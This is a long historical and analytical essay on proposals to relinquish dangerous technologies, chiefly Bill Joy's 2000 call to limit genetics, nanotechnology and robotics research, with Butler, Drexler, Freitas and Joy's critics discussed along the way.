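# Proposals to relinquish dangerous technologies before the 2023 AI pause debate

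## What it means to relinquish a technology

Technological relinquishment is a decision not to develop a technology, or not to pursue a line of research, because it is considered too dangerous. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, popularized the term. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, proposed relinquishing parts of genetics, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) and robotics. He described relinquishment as limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". Before Joy, a novelist, a bishop and a number of biologists and diplomats had proposed not inventing something, or at least pausing work on it, and some of that work did stop. By March 2023, when an open letter asked AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems, people had been making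 such proposals for 160 years.

Relinquishment means that an activity does not take place, whereas regulation lets it continue under conditions. The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969 without waiting for any other country to do the same. Many countries, by contrast, regulate the editing of human embryos through the licensing rules for fertility treatment (Kaan, Xafis and colleagues, *Germline genome editing*, 2021).

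Kaan and colleagues define a moratorium as the temporary suspension of an otherwise permitted activity, either for a fixed term or until some event occurs, and conclude that a permanent moratorium is a contradiction in terms. The ETC Group, which campaigns on new technologies, called for a moratorium without a fixed term. According to Hughes (2007), in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, it wanted all nanotechnology research to stop until the safety issues had been investigated and the social effects softened.

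"Pause" is a looser word, and usually means a moratorium after which everyone expects the work to resume. The Bishop of Ripon suggested one in September 1927, in a sermon at Leeds, where the British Association for the Advancement of Science had been meeting. Time's *At Leeds* reports his suggestion that human happiness might not suffer if every physics and chemistry laboratory closed for ten years and people put the energy into learning to get on with one another. According to The Spectator (1927), his reason was that science had outrun people's capacity to absorb it. The New York Times wrote that he could hardly have been serious.

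A permanent ban is a rule with no end date. Under the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, for example, member states undertake never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. Joy treats the convention as relinquishment put into law. Bans and relinquishment often go together, but one can exist without the other. Relinquishment is a decision that a laboratory or government makes about its own work, whereas a ban also covers people who have made no such decision. Hughes recounts that the Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its biological weapons program, so it was subject to a ban on weapons it had not relinquished.

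These categories partly overlap. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of ideas for dealing with dangerous AI, puts regulation and relinquishment under separate headings. Yet under regulation it lists review boards whose powers range from supervising a project to forbidding it, and a proposed treaty under which states would temporarily prohibit a line of research once a body of experts found reasonable cause for concern. Readers can therefore learn more about a proposal from its terms than from its label.

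### The four choices

Anyone who proposes relinquishing a technology has to decide what should be given up, who should give it up, for how long, and who will check that they do.

People can give up knowledge of a technology, its development or its use. In the embryo editing example, a country could forbid research into the technique, allow research but forbid turning it into a medical procedure, or forbid only starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Most existing law is closest to the last option. Kaan and colleagues cite a survey of 18 countries that found general bans on clinical use, some with exceptions and others too vague to guide anyone. Joy wanted to stop at the earliest stage, knowledge, because ideas are easy to copy and nobody can recall them once they are out. Stopping there sacrifices a lot, since the same knowledge may be needed for a vaccine. Matthijs Maas, who writes on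 law and AI, uses a less demanding standard in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), where "restraint" means withholding a technology indefinitely from development "or at least deployment".

Relinquishing a technology also involves choosing how much of it to give up. Broad relinquishment means giving up a whole field, such as nanotechnology. Fine-grained relinquishment, a term used by the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, means giving up particular dangerous designs or uses while other work in the field continues.

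One scientist, a profession, a company, a single state or all states together may relinquish a technology. Joy quotes Hans Bethe, a physicist who had worked on the first atomic bomb, appealing to every scientist to stop work on weapons of mass destruction. The Baruch Plan, which the United States put to the United Nations in 1946, addressed governments. It grew out of a proposal that states hand their nuclear weapons work to an international agency, but the United Nations never adopted the plan. Maas distinguishes unilateral from coordinated restraint, and which one a proposal needs depends on where the danger comes from. A state that fears others will copy its weapons can make itself safer by not inventing them. If any one developer could cause the catastrophe, one state's abstention does little. Sotala and Yampolskiy think this may be true of AI, where a single uncooperative nation could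 be enough.

Duration is often the least thought through of the four, though it looks the simplest. A fixed term can expire while the danger remains unchanged. Tying the end of a moratorium to a condition avoids that problem, but someone has to choose the condition. Kaan and colleagues want that choice defended, with an explanation of why this event was chosen and how lifting the moratorium then would serve its original purpose. A condition that nobody can meet turns a moratorium into a ban. Some proposals leave the duration open. Sotala and Yampolskiy mention a proposal by Weng and colleagues to outlaw human-level AI either permanently or until society finds a way to settle the conflict of values that such machines would bring. Joy named neither a date nor a condition.

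Proposals most often leave verification for later. Nuclear power has had an inspectorate, the International Atomic Energy Agency, since 1957, but the Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975 with no means of investigating anyone. Joy thought that verification becomes harder in direct proportion to the difficulty of telling forbidden work from legitimate work, so the choice of what to give up largely determines whether anyone can confirm that it is gone. For example, a closed laboratory is easy to recognise, but an open one whose staff avoid a certain experiment looks like any other.

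### Dual use, self-replication and machine intelligence

The technologies in these debates tend to have one or both of two properties that make the choices harder. One is dual use, meaning that the same research or equipment serves both peaceful and harmful ends. Hughes's main example is the nuclear power industry, which produces material that can also go into bombs, so a government that wants electricity without weapons has to keep that material from being used in them. Research with a peaceful aim can also produce something harmful by accident. Hughes mentions Australian researchers who were trying to make a viral contraceptive and accidentally made a strain of mousepox that was 100% lethal to mice.

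The other property is self-replication, the ability of an organism, device or program to make copies of itself which can then copy themselves. Joy contrasted this with a bomb, which goes off only once. A bacterium that divides every twenty minutes would have more than a billion descendants after ten hours if nothing stopped it. Computer worms, programs that spread from machine to machine, grow in the same way. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, a worm called Slammer infected more than 90% of the vulnerable computers on the internet within ten minutes and had reached at least 75,000 machines within half an hour.

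A ban on a self-replicating technology may have to prevent every release. A ban on an ordinary weapon can survive a few violations, because the harm stays roughly in proportion to the number of weapons. But a single release of something that copies itself may do as much damage as a hundred, so a ban that 99 out of 100 laboratories obey may fail completely. The actual damage depends on whether the copies run out of food, fuel or victims, and on how fast anyone can respond. Joy, who had spent much of his career on computer networking, readily called a worm that takes down a network a nuisance, but he worried about self-replication in the physical world.

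Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of intellectual work, including work that is new to it. A program that only plays chess, by contrast, is "narrow" AI. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine intelligence that occurs when AI systems design better AI systems. Each new system is also better at design, so each round of improvement may come sooner or go further than the last. Texts from before about 2015 often call this the singularity.

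The self-improvement loop runs away only if there are enough possible improvements for each round to make the next one easier. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who objected that there are no good examples of algorithms that anyone could improve indefinitely. They also cite the engineer J. Storrs Hall, who expected a machine to do better by trading with others than by working on itself alone, though he allowed that a community of such machines might still leave people behind.

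For relinquishment, how fast machine intelligence rises matters more than how far. If it rises over decades, governments can watch it and adjust the rules. If it takes only months, they would have no time to do so, and any decision to stop would have to come before anyone built the first system capable of starting the rise, when the evidence of danger is weakest.

### Samuel Butler's letter of 1863

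Self-replication and the fear of stopping too late both appear in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter printed in The Press of Christchurch, New Zealand, on 13 June 1863. Samuel Butler, who later became known as a novelist, wrote it under the pseudonym Cellarius. He was a recent Cambridge graduate who had emigrated to farm sheep, and he had obtained a copy of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* soon after arriving.

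Butler applied Darwin's theory of evolution to machines. He argued that they had developed, from the lever to the steamship Great Eastern, far faster than any animal or plant, and that usefulness to people played the part that natural selection plays in nature. He thought small watches might one day drive large clocks to extinction. People were giving machines ever more power to regulate themselves, which he believed would do for them what intellect had done for humans, and he expected that people would eventually become the inferior species.

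Butler expected machines to treat human beings as human beings treat horses and dogs, not to massacre them. People would probably live more comfortably than before, since the machines would need them for feeding, repairs and producing their young. That dependence might not last. Butler observed that machinery already helped to make machinery, and that people had an interest in developing the process further.

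Butler called for "war to the death" on machines, the destruction of every one of them, and a return to the primitive condition of the human race. If people said this was impossible, he argued, that proved their servitude to machines had already begun. This argument is hard to escape because the objection counts as evidence for it. It also makes a serious point about timing, since a society that waits until a technology is plainly dangerous may by then be unable to live without it.

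Sotala and Yampolskiy call relinquishment possibly the earliest approach anyone proposed to the dangers of AGI, and they cite Butler's 1863 letter. They say he warned that machines would end up destroying humans entirely, but he predicted domestication. It is also doubtful that he was proposing anything. Taylor and Dorin, in *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of the idea of self-reproducing machines, note that in 1865 he published a second letter in The Press that treated machines as extensions of the human body and a good influence on human evolution. He returned to the darker version in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), in which a fictional people have destroyed their more recent machines. Some reviewers thought this part of the book mocked Darwin, and Butler wrote to Darwin on 11 May 1872 to apologize for the misunderstanding. He called the theory that machines would supplant people obviously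 absurd, and said that he had first worked it out "for mere fun". The 1863 letter is therefore a weak precedent for advocating relinquishment, but it is better evidence of how early someone could assemble the reasoning, whether or not he was joking.

Butler's proposal is also the most extreme on record, judged by the four choices. He would have had people give up every machine, everywhere and permanently, and he did not say who would check that they had.

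### Dates

- 1863: Butler called for the destruction of all machines.
- 1927: The Bishop of Ripon suggested closing physics and chemistry laboratories for ten years.
- 1946: The United States presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations.
- 1965: The British mathematician I. J. Good described the intelligence explosion.
- 1969: The United States renounced biological weapons.
- 1972: The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature.
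- 1974: A group of leading biologists asked colleagues to hold off from certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different organisms.
- 1975: Scientists at the Asilomar conference in California agreed on safety rules under which most of those experiments could resume.
- 1993: The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge published his essay on the technological singularity.
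- April 2000: Joy proposed relinquishment in Wired magazine.
- October 2000: Kurzweil replied to Joy in *Promise and Peril*.
- 2005: The United Nations General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration against human cloning.
- 2014: The United States government paused funding for certain experiments that could make viruses more dangerous.
- 2017: The United States government lifted that pause.
- 2018: The Chinese scientist He Jiankui's announcement of gene-edited babies set off calls for an international moratorium.
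- March 2023: An open letter called for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model.

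## Bill Joy's argument for giving up dangerous research

Joy had spent 25 years building the kind of technology he came to fear. As a graduate student at Berkeley in the 1970s, he developed the university's version of the Unix operating system. At Sun Microsystems, where he was chief scientist, he helped design microprocessors and worked on the Java programming language. Markoff (2000), in a news report on Joy's Wired essay, pointed out that such warnings had usually come from social critics or from scientists outside the mainstream. People in the computer industry almost always expected the benefits of new technology to outweigh the harm.

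Joy dated his unease to the autumn of 1998, when he met Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar during a technology conference. Joy was sitting with the philosopher John Searle, who resumed an argument with Kurzweil from earlier in the day. Kurzweil said that people would become robots or fuse with them, and Searle replied that this could not happen because robots could not be conscious. Joy's later argument does not depend on who was right about consciousness, since a machine can compete with people without being conscious. Joy had always taken claims like Kurzweil's for science fiction, but he respected Kurzweil's record as an inventor. Kurzweil gave him part of the manuscript of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, a hopeful book in which people come close to immortality by merging with machines. Reading it convinced Joy that Kurzweil was understating the chance of a bad outcome.

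Joy first set out his worries in October 1999, in a short talk that the American Academy of Arts and Sciences later printed as *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads* (2000). The talk covers most of the same dangers as the essay, but in it Joy asked only for a discussion and did not call for relinquishment until six months later.

### Kaczynski and Moravec

One passage in Kurzweil's manuscript troubled Joy most. Its author supposed that computer scientists build machines that do everything better than people, and considered two cases. In the first, people let the machines decide. Nobody seizes power or formally gives it away, but people hand over one decision after another because the machines decide better, until the system is too complex for anyone to run and switching it off would amount to suicide. In the second, a small elite keeps control of the machines and no longer needs anyone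 else's labor. It may kill everyone else, induce them to have fewer children, or keep them comfortable and purposeless, like domestic animals.

Joy turned the page and found that the author was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and gravely injured Joy's friend, the computer scientist David Gelernter. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane, but he saw some merit in the reasoning of this one passage. He began showing it to friends and watching them discover who had written it. Kaczynski's account of slowly growing dependence on machines resembles Samuel Butler's 1863 argument that people who cannot give up their machines are already the machines' servants.

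In his book *Robot*, Hans Moravec, a leading robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that in a completely free market robot industries would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until humans could not afford to live. He compared people with the marsupials of South America. When a land bridge joined the two Americas, placental mammals with slightly better metabolisms and nervous systems came south and wiped out almost all the marsupials within a few thousand years. He thought taxes might let people live well off the robots' work, perhaps for a long while, but he expected robots to succeed humanity in the end.

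Joy took these passages to Danny Hillis, a computer designer whose judgment he trusted. Hillis answered that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. He may have been right, but his answer is not very reassuring, because Kaczynski expected people to lose control in just that way.

### The premises

Kaczynski and Moravec described futures that need no accident and no terrorist. Joy's own case for relinquishment relies mostly on accidents and terrorists. Put in order, it runs like this:

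1. Genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR, in Joy's abbreviation) can all produce things that copy themselves, so one accident or attack could spread far beyond the place where it began.
2. Causing such harm takes knowledge. It does not take rare materials or large facilities, so a small group or even one person could do it.
3. Companies are developing these technologies for profit, and governments cannot realistically confine the work to state laboratories.
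4. People cannot count on escaping into space.
5. Nobody could build defensive shields in time, and the shields would be at least as dangerous as the things they guard against.
6. No benefit from these technologies is worth a serious risk of human extinction.
7. The remaining option is therefore to limit development of the technologies that are too dangerous, by limiting the pursuit of "certain kinds of knowledge".

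Joy's argument depends on the premise about extinction, though he never states it so bluntly. He accepts that GNR technologies might cure most diseases and lengthen life. Without the premise, a reader who agreed with him about every danger could still think those benefits worth the risk.

Joy contrasted the new technologies throughout with nuclear weapons. A state that wants a bomb needs uranium or plutonium and a large plant to process it, and other states can watch for the plant or withhold the material. Joy thought the new technologies would have no such bottleneck, and he called the result knowledge-enabled mass destruction. He explained why to Walker in *An Interview with Bill Joy* (2000). Biologists still needed laboratory experiments, but they dreamed of engineering organisms on computers. As each field became more computational, the barrier to entry would fall and finally disappear.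 He told Walker that he was less concerned about a James Bond megalomaniac than about a normal business venture with an unforeseen and disastrous result.

Six years later, in an interview with Huang (2006), *How much do we need to know?*, he gave a concrete example, citing an article in the journal Science about the 1918 influenza virus. The virus was too dangerous to send by courier, so a laboratory that wanted to study it should reconstruct it, and anyone could download the gene sequences of pathogens from the internet. Making a virus from a sequence still takes equipment, ingredients and practice, however, so knowledge alone is not quite enough even in the field where this premise fits best.

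The premise about commerce makes relinquishment look necessary but also unlikely to succeed. If companies everywhere are developing a profitable technology, governments will struggle to confine it, but they will also struggle to stop it. As the knowledge becomes easier to obtain and more widespread, it becomes both more dangerous and harder to give up. Joy told Markoff that he doubted anyone could rein in development in the commercial world.

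Joy briefly considered escape into space. Some people wanted to colonize the galaxy with von Neumann probes, spacecraft that would build copies of themselves at each star they reached. He asked who would take responsibility for most of humanity, left behind on Earth, and suspected that the colonists would take their problems with them. The probes would also be self-replicating robots, so anyone able to build them would already have one of the technologies people were trying to escape.

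### Drexler's replicator

Joy took his most extreme example of self-replication from K. Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularized nanotechnology. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler (1986) described an "assembler", a machine smaller than a cell that would build objects by placing atoms one at a time or in small groups. With the right instructions and supplies, it could build another assembler. Drexler estimated that its arms, tape reader, chemical processors and simple computer would contain fewer than 150 million atoms in total, then assumed a billion to be safe. At a million atoms per second, the machine would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or just under 17 minutes, which is about as long as a bacterium takes in good conditions.

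Each copy also starts copying, so the population doubles every 1,000 seconds and reaches 2^(*t*/1000) machines after *t* seconds. Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, which allows 36 doublings and produces 2^36, or about 68.7 billion, machines. If the original did all the work, it would make 36 copies in that time.

Even 68.7 billion of these machines would be hard to see. A machine made of a billion carbon atoms weighs about 2 × 10^-17 kilograms, so together they would weigh a little over a milligram. But the machines would reach a metric ton after about 65 doublings, or 18 hours, and the mass of the Earth after about 138 doublings, or 38 hours.

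Drexler did not think this would happen. He noted that the first replicator, which he had imagined floating in a bottle of chemicals, would use them up long before then. His calculation shows how fast unrestrained doubling is, but any real replicator would face limits. Later in the book he described the danger that nanotechnologists came to call "gray goo", in which tough, omnivorous artificial "bacteria" outcompete real ones and reduce the biosphere to dust in days. Joy quoted that description and added that a simple laboratory accident could cause it.

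In the month the essay appeared, Robert Freitas, a researcher at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, worked out some of the limits on self-replicating machines in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000). He first calculated that if the supply of carbon in living things were the only limit, machines that copied themselves in 100 seconds could consume the whole biosphere in about two hours. He then accounted for the factors this calculation leaves out.

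Replicators would have to feed on living things, which supply both carbon and fuel, because ordinary rock contains far too little energy. The designs of the time also used much more sulfur than living things or the Earth's crust contain. Waiting for enough of it could slow copying by a factor of up to 41, although better designs might avoid some shortages. A machine that works very fast and runs very hot also becomes unreliable, because errors increase with heat. Freitas describes a tiny force sensor that has a 0.2 percent chance of a wrong reading at about room temperature and a 16 percent chance at 1,000 kelvin. Replicators drifting on the wind from a single release point would need about a month to cover the globe, but an attacker who used a million release points could cut that to 40 minutes.

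Freitas's best-known estimate, based on waste heat, is that replicators working slowly enough to add only about 4°C to global warming would need roughly 20 months to consume the biosphere. Faster machines are possible, but they would give off more heat and the authorities would notice them sooner. Freitas concluded that all the scenarios he examined appeared to leave time to detect an outbreak and deploy defenses against it. That time helps only if there are defenses to deploy, and Joy denied that there would be. Freitas also disagreed with Joy about accidents. He thought that a machine able to eat the biosphere would take a long and deliberate effort to build and was highly unlikely to arise by mistake.

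### The shield

Drexler expected a period of danger before defenses were ready. He wrote that dangerous replicators would be far simpler to design than systems to stop them, just as a bacterium is far simpler than an immune system. To buy time, he proposed that whoever developed assemblers first should keep the fully programmable ones inside tiny sealed laboratories that destroyed their contents if anyone tried to open them. The public would get limited assemblers that could make houses or computers but that nobody could easily reprogram.

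Meanwhile the developers would work on what Drexler called an active shield, made of nanomachines that would behave somewhat like white blood cells, finding and destroying dangerous replicators of every sort. Engineers and hobbyists would pit threats and shields against one another inside the sealed laboratories, and later test the promising shields in Earthlike environments in space. He thought this possible mainly because cells and organisms still defend themselves successfully after a billion years of competition with viruses and bacteria.

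Joy turned the comparison against him, writing that nothing could prevent the shield from attacking the biosphere, just as immune systems sometimes attack the body they are supposed to protect. He did not describe how, but it might happen if the shield mistook harmless microbes for dangerous replicators. Its designers would have to choose how suspicious to make it. If it were too lenient, it would miss an attack, and if it were too strict, it would kill living things wherever it had spread, which would have to be nearly everywhere. It would probably also have to multiply to keep up with an enemy that multiplies, which would make it a dangerous replicator itself.

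Joy also told Walker that a defense has to be perfect because an attacker needs to succeed only once. No single measure stops all viruses, so a general defense would have to deal with unknown threats as well as known ones, which he considered impossible. Freitas's figures did not change his mind. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) quotes his response of late 2000 that a nanotechnological shield seemed "so outlandishly dangerous" that he could not imagine anyone trying to deploy it.

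A shield of this kind would certainly be frightening to switch on, and no test in a sealed laboratory could reproduce the whole biosphere. Still, "nothing could prevent" is a stronger claim than Joy supports. Drexler had written at length about making machines reliable through redundant parts, independent designs and patient testing, and Joy does not explain why all of these methods must fail.

Joy then extended his conclusion to genetics and robotics in two sentences, but for genetics it looks wrong. A vaccine is a shield against a self-replicating threat, and approved vaccines are far less dangerous than the diseases they prevent. Joy later invested in such shields. He told Huang that his venture capital firm had raised $200 million for biodefense and pandemic preparedness, to pay for antiviral drugs, better surveillance, rapid diagnosis and vaccines that could be made quickly.

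### The odds of extinction

Joy cites two estimates to show how much is at stake. The philosopher John Leslie put the risk of human extinction at at least 30 percent. Kurzweil gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through", but added that people had always accused him of being an optimist.

Joy reports no calculation behind either number, and both are best read as personal judgments. Leslie's estimate comes from *The End of the World* (1996), a book about the possible causes of human extinction in general, so it does not measure the risk from GNR technologies. Joy also gives no period for either estimate. A 30 percent risk within one century would be an emergency, while the same risk spread evenly over five centuries is about 7 percent per century, which is still bad but leaves more time to respond.

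Leslie thought the risk was substantially higher for anyone who accepts the physicist Brandon Carter's "doomsday argument". Suppose, using invented totals, that 200 billion people will ever live if humanity dies out soon, and 200 trillion if it does not. About 100 billion have been born so far. Those first 100 billion would be half of all people in the short history, but only one in 2,000 in the long one. Finding oneself among them is therefore 1,000 times more likely if the history is short. On this reasoning, someone who had given early extinction a 1 percent chance should raise it to about 91 percent.

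The doomsday argument assumes that people may treat themselves as a random draw from everyone who will ever live, which is disputed. It also needs an initial estimate to revise. Joy quotes Leslie making this second point in a footnote. In his Academy talk, Joy relied on the argument more openly to support the suspicion that people now live at a uniquely dangerous time, though he called it controversial.

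Even if both estimates were sound, they would not show that relinquishment is the right response. That depends on how much relinquishment would lower the risk, and Joy cites no estimate of that.

### Other options

Joy called relinquishment the only realistic alternative he could see, after rejecting space travel and shields. Drexler had considered a longer list of options in 1986, including relinquishment, and reached the opposite conclusion. He thought researchers who abstained would achieve nothing, because others would carry on. A ban in one country would give another country the lead, perhaps a more repressive one. He found a verifiable worldwide ban more promising, but saw no natural place to draw the line, since biochemistry leads to nanotechnology and ordinary computing leads to AI in small, useful steps. Inspectors would also have trouble finding a microscopic machine or a piece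 of software. He instead supported "selective, intelligently targeted delay", meaning that activists would help to hold back particular threats until defenses were ready.

Joy reread *Engines of Creation* in 1999 and was struck by how naive some of its proposed safeguards seemed. The only one he names is the shield, and he does not go through Drexler's case against bans.

He also judged shields by a standard that relinquishment cannot meet. If a single release could be fatal, both a defense and a ban have to be perfect. An imperfect ban and an imperfect defense might do better together than either alone. For example, a government could let fewer laboratories handle a dangerous virus, which makes an escape less likely, and also stockpile a vaccine in case one happens. Joy did not discuss combining the two in the essay.

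Joy's later remarks suggest that he was not satisfied with his answer either. He told Wired in 2003 (*Hope Is a Lousy Defense*) that he had written two manuscripts of a book to follow the essay. He was holding back the second, which was about what to do, because its prescriptions did not satisfy him. According to Freitas and Merkle, he said around the same time that people should do whatever they could "to give the good guys a head start", which is close to Drexler's position.

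By 2006 Joy was proposing to use insurance. Companies would pay in advance for the catastrophes they might cause, and the products that were most expensive to insure would leave the market. Actuaries, rather than regulators, would in effect decide which technologies to relinquish through the prices they set. But in a footnote from 2000, Joy had cited a paper on regulating nanotechnology in which David Forrest points out that no developer could ever cover the cost of destroying the biosphere. An honest insurer would therefore have to refuse any project with a real chance of causing such destruction, and someone would still have to decide which projects those were.

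### Whole fields or parts of them

Joy did not say whether "limit" meant broad or fine-grained relinquishment, but his wording mostly supports the fine-grained kind. He wrote about relinquishing "certain GNR technologies". He thought that golden rice, engineered to contain vitamin A, was probably a good thing if its developers took proper care. He wanted inspectors to distinguish relinquished activities from legitimate ones, which makes sense only if some activities remain legitimate. His main concern about genetic engineering was also specific, namely that someone would create a "white plague", like the engineered disease that a molecular biologist releases in revenge in Frank Herbert's novel of that name.

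Joy never listed what people should give up, and the list would be hard to keep short because he proposed to start by limiting knowledge. To prevent anyone from designing a white plague, governments would have to restrict a lot of research on how viruses infect cells, which vaccine developers also need.

Joy came closest to proposing a specific rule in his conversation with Huang, where he objected to scientists publishing the gene sequences of pathogens. He believed that handling some information differently would greatly lower the risk without reducing innovation much. This proposal would leave almost all genetics research unrestricted. It is also easier to assess than the essay's proposal, because people can argue about how much a given sequence helps vaccine makers and attackers.

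### One argument for three technologies

Joy's premises fit genetics best. Viruses and bacteria already copy themselves, the tools are spreading, and most of the work has medical or commercial value. The weak point is his claim that defenses must be as dangerous as the threat.

Joy's case against nanotechnology research depends on whether anyone needs to build replicators that can live in the wild. In 2000 many people assumed so, largely because of Drexler's book, but by 2004 Drexler himself disagreed. *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), a news report on one of his papers, explains that large-scale manufacturing with molecular machines does not require self-replicating ones. The machines could sit inside a factory, unable to move about or use natural resources. Drexler later called the gray goo scenario "an obsolete distraction" in Times Higher Education's *You have been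 'grey gooed'*. Someone could still build a free-living replicator on purpose, with great difficulty. But if ordinary manufacturing does not use them, the laboratory accident that Joy feared becomes much less likely. People could also ban free-living replicators and continue the rest of the research.

Robotics fits Joy's argument least well. Drexler had written that, without molecular machinery, robots would need factories to make every part, including the computer chips, and mines and power stations to supply those factories, before they could reproduce. Nobody could build all of that in a basement with knowledge alone. Moravec also described a different kind of danger, in which robot industries displace people by competing with them in a legal market. Keeping dangerous knowledge away from terrorists would not prevent this.

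Joy's premise that knowledge alone could enable mass destruction only partly fits AI without a robot body. Developing the most capable models takes data centers full of specialized chips, which is closer to the nuclear industry, so the premise is mostly false at that stage. It becomes much more accurate once someone releases a trained model, because the model is a file and is easier to copy than any organism, although running it still takes hardware. Joy may have been too quick to treat replication on computer networks as a mere nuisance, since he was thinking of programs that could do little except spread.

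### The forecasts in 2026

Joy felt a sense of urgency because he thought the breakthrough to molecular assemblers was quite likely within 20 years, by 2020. As of late 2026, nobody had announced a general-purpose assembler. He based his opinion on news from a physicist friend, Brosl Hasslacher, who told him in the summer of 1999 that electronics made from individual molecules had become practical. Joy expected the new circuits to become enormously lucrative within the decade and to draw investment into the rest of nanotechnology, but silicon chips continued to dominate the market.

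Joy's prediction about computing power was more accurate, though he was wrong about which technology would make it possible. He predicted that by 2030 manufacturers would be able to build, in quantity, machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. Those computers did very roughly a billion calculations per second, so the predicted machines would do about a quadrillion. Nvidia's H100, a data center chip that went on sale in 2022, reaches that speed in the low-precision arithmetic that AI systems use. The gain in high-precision arithmetic is much smaller, and an ordinary laptop is still far short of the predicted speed. Joy expected silicon to approach its physical limits around 2010 and molecular electronics to keep progress going after that. Instead, manufacturers kept shrinking silicon transistors and designed chips that do thousands of calculations at once.

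He also thought that this computing power would make an intelligent robot possible by 2030. Many readers found that the least believable part of the essay. The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us*, a summary from March 2000, ended with "considerable cynicism" about whether a robotic world was possible in our lifetimes. It also speculated that some provable principle might stop a machine from being more intelligent than its inventor. By December 2026 AI systems had proved theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades, and they were writing most of the code at the companies that develop them. Joy's date for machine intelligence therefore looks much better than his date for assemblers. His prediction about what would follow was less successful. He called it "only a small step" from an intelligent robot to a robot species that could make evolved copies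 of itself, but the most capable AI systems of 2026 have no bodies, and they run on hardware that still depends on human mines, factories and power stations.

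## Objections to Joy's proposal and the answers to them

The press treated Joy's essay as news largely because of who had written it. On 12 March 2000, the day before the magazine went on sale, Garreau (2000) wrote in the Washington Post, in *From Internet Scientist, a Preview of Extinction*, that a respected creator of the information age feared "something like extinction" within two generations. He quoted the internet pioneer Stewart Brand, who called Joy "the adult in the room". Canada's Globe and Mail also emphasized Joy's reputation in its headline, *Technology close to being out of control, respected Silicon Valley figure writes* (2000). The warning was more surprising because Joy had just written a cheerful Fortune cover article, "Digital Wonders". He told Markoff that the article was about short-term issues in the computer industry, while the essay was about long-term forces that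 would be harder to control.

Joy told Garreau that he meant his warning to recall Albert Einstein's 1939 letter to President Roosevelt about the atomic bomb. Charles Gibson repeated the comparison on the television program Good Morning America. In Reason's *Joy, to the World*, the writer Virginia Postrel pointed out that the comparison came from Joy himself, and that Einstein had not advised Roosevelt to renounce the bomb.

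Wired printed about ten pages of responses from 85 readers in its July issue. *Responses to Joy in Wired* (2000), a mailing-list post by a critic who had hoped the responses would attack Joy, reports that most were generally favorable. Many readers praised Joy for raising the subject, which did not commit them to giving up any technology. The novelist Bruce Sterling, for example, approved of a technologist publicly confessing to a moral crisis.

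Technologists who replied at length mostly rejected Joy's proposal. Karin (2000), who directed a national supercomputing partnership, disagreed with most of Joy's analysis but called the discussion invaluable. He asked why Joy had singled out three technologies when computing already raised hard questions, such as whether to implant tracking chips in small children.

Some critics thought Joy had exaggerated the danger or that nobody could know how large it was. Others thought relinquishment could not work, or that it would be wrong even if it did. These objections do not all support one another. For example, a critic who says molecular machines are too far off to worry about cannot consistently argue that relinquishing them would soon deprive patients of cures.

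### Social forces

Brown and Duguid (2000), in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, accused Joy of tunnel vision. John Seely Brown was chief scientist at Xerox, and Paul Duguid studied the social side of technology at Berkeley. They recalled that futurists of the 1950s had expected a small nuclear power plant in every home. Those futurists had looked only at the technology and missed the protesters, regulators, treaties and worried neighbors that would drastically slow it. Brown and Duguid expected similar forces to act on genetics, nanotechnology and robotics.

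Brown and Duguid also complained that futurists count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", treating every step after the first as trivial. They thought Joy had made an enormous leap from peptides (short chains of amino acids) that copy themselves in a laboratory to a species of robots.

*Don't Count Society Out* (Brown and Duguid 2001), a longer version of their reply, argues that nothing replicates entirely by itself, because every replicator needs a suitable environment. Their example was a tropical seaweed that had escaped from aquariums and was spreading along the French coast, where it had no predators and the native seaweeds could not organize against it. People can organize, and have limited the spread of disease with sanitary codes and handwashing. They can also disconnect a computer from a network. Artificial replicators would start out fragile and dependent on special conditions, which would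 give people a way to control them.

This is a good answer to Joy's fear of accidents with nanotechnology, and it fits Freitas's finding that replicators would face physical limits, but it is a weaker answer to engineered disease. Brown and Duguid pointed out that a virus that is too efficient kills its host and so destroys its own habitat. But such a virus could kill a great many people before it died out, and an attacker may not care whether it survives. The limit also largely doesn't apply to a virus that spreads before its victims feel ill.

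Brown and Duguid also thought that warnings like Joy's tend not to come true, because people act on them. Their example was Thomas Malthus, the economist who argued around 1800 that population would outgrow the food supply. By his reasoning, population would be 256 times larger by 2000 and food production only nine times larger. Population actually grew about sixfold, and food production kept up. In 2000 Brown and Duguid wrote that Malthus had helped to prevent the future he predicted, but their 2001 account does not support this. There they credited better farming and the move to cities, where people wanted smaller families, and they blamed Malthus for encouraging harsh laws against the poor.

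The year 2000 computer bug, which they mention in passing, is a better example. Programmers knew what the defect was and when it would cause failures, and the companies that owned the faulty systems had strong reasons to pay for repairs. Few of those conditions hold for a disease that someone might design at an unknown date.

Even when a warning works, it may do so by persuading people to give up a technology. Regulation, treaties and boycotts are among the ways a society does this, so Brown and Duguid were partly describing how Joy could get what he wanted. They objected mainly to his reliance on individual scientists refusing dangerous work, and called for new institutions instead. Joy agreed new institutions were necessary but doubted they would arrive in time. He told Walker that technology was evolving about a thousand times faster than culture.

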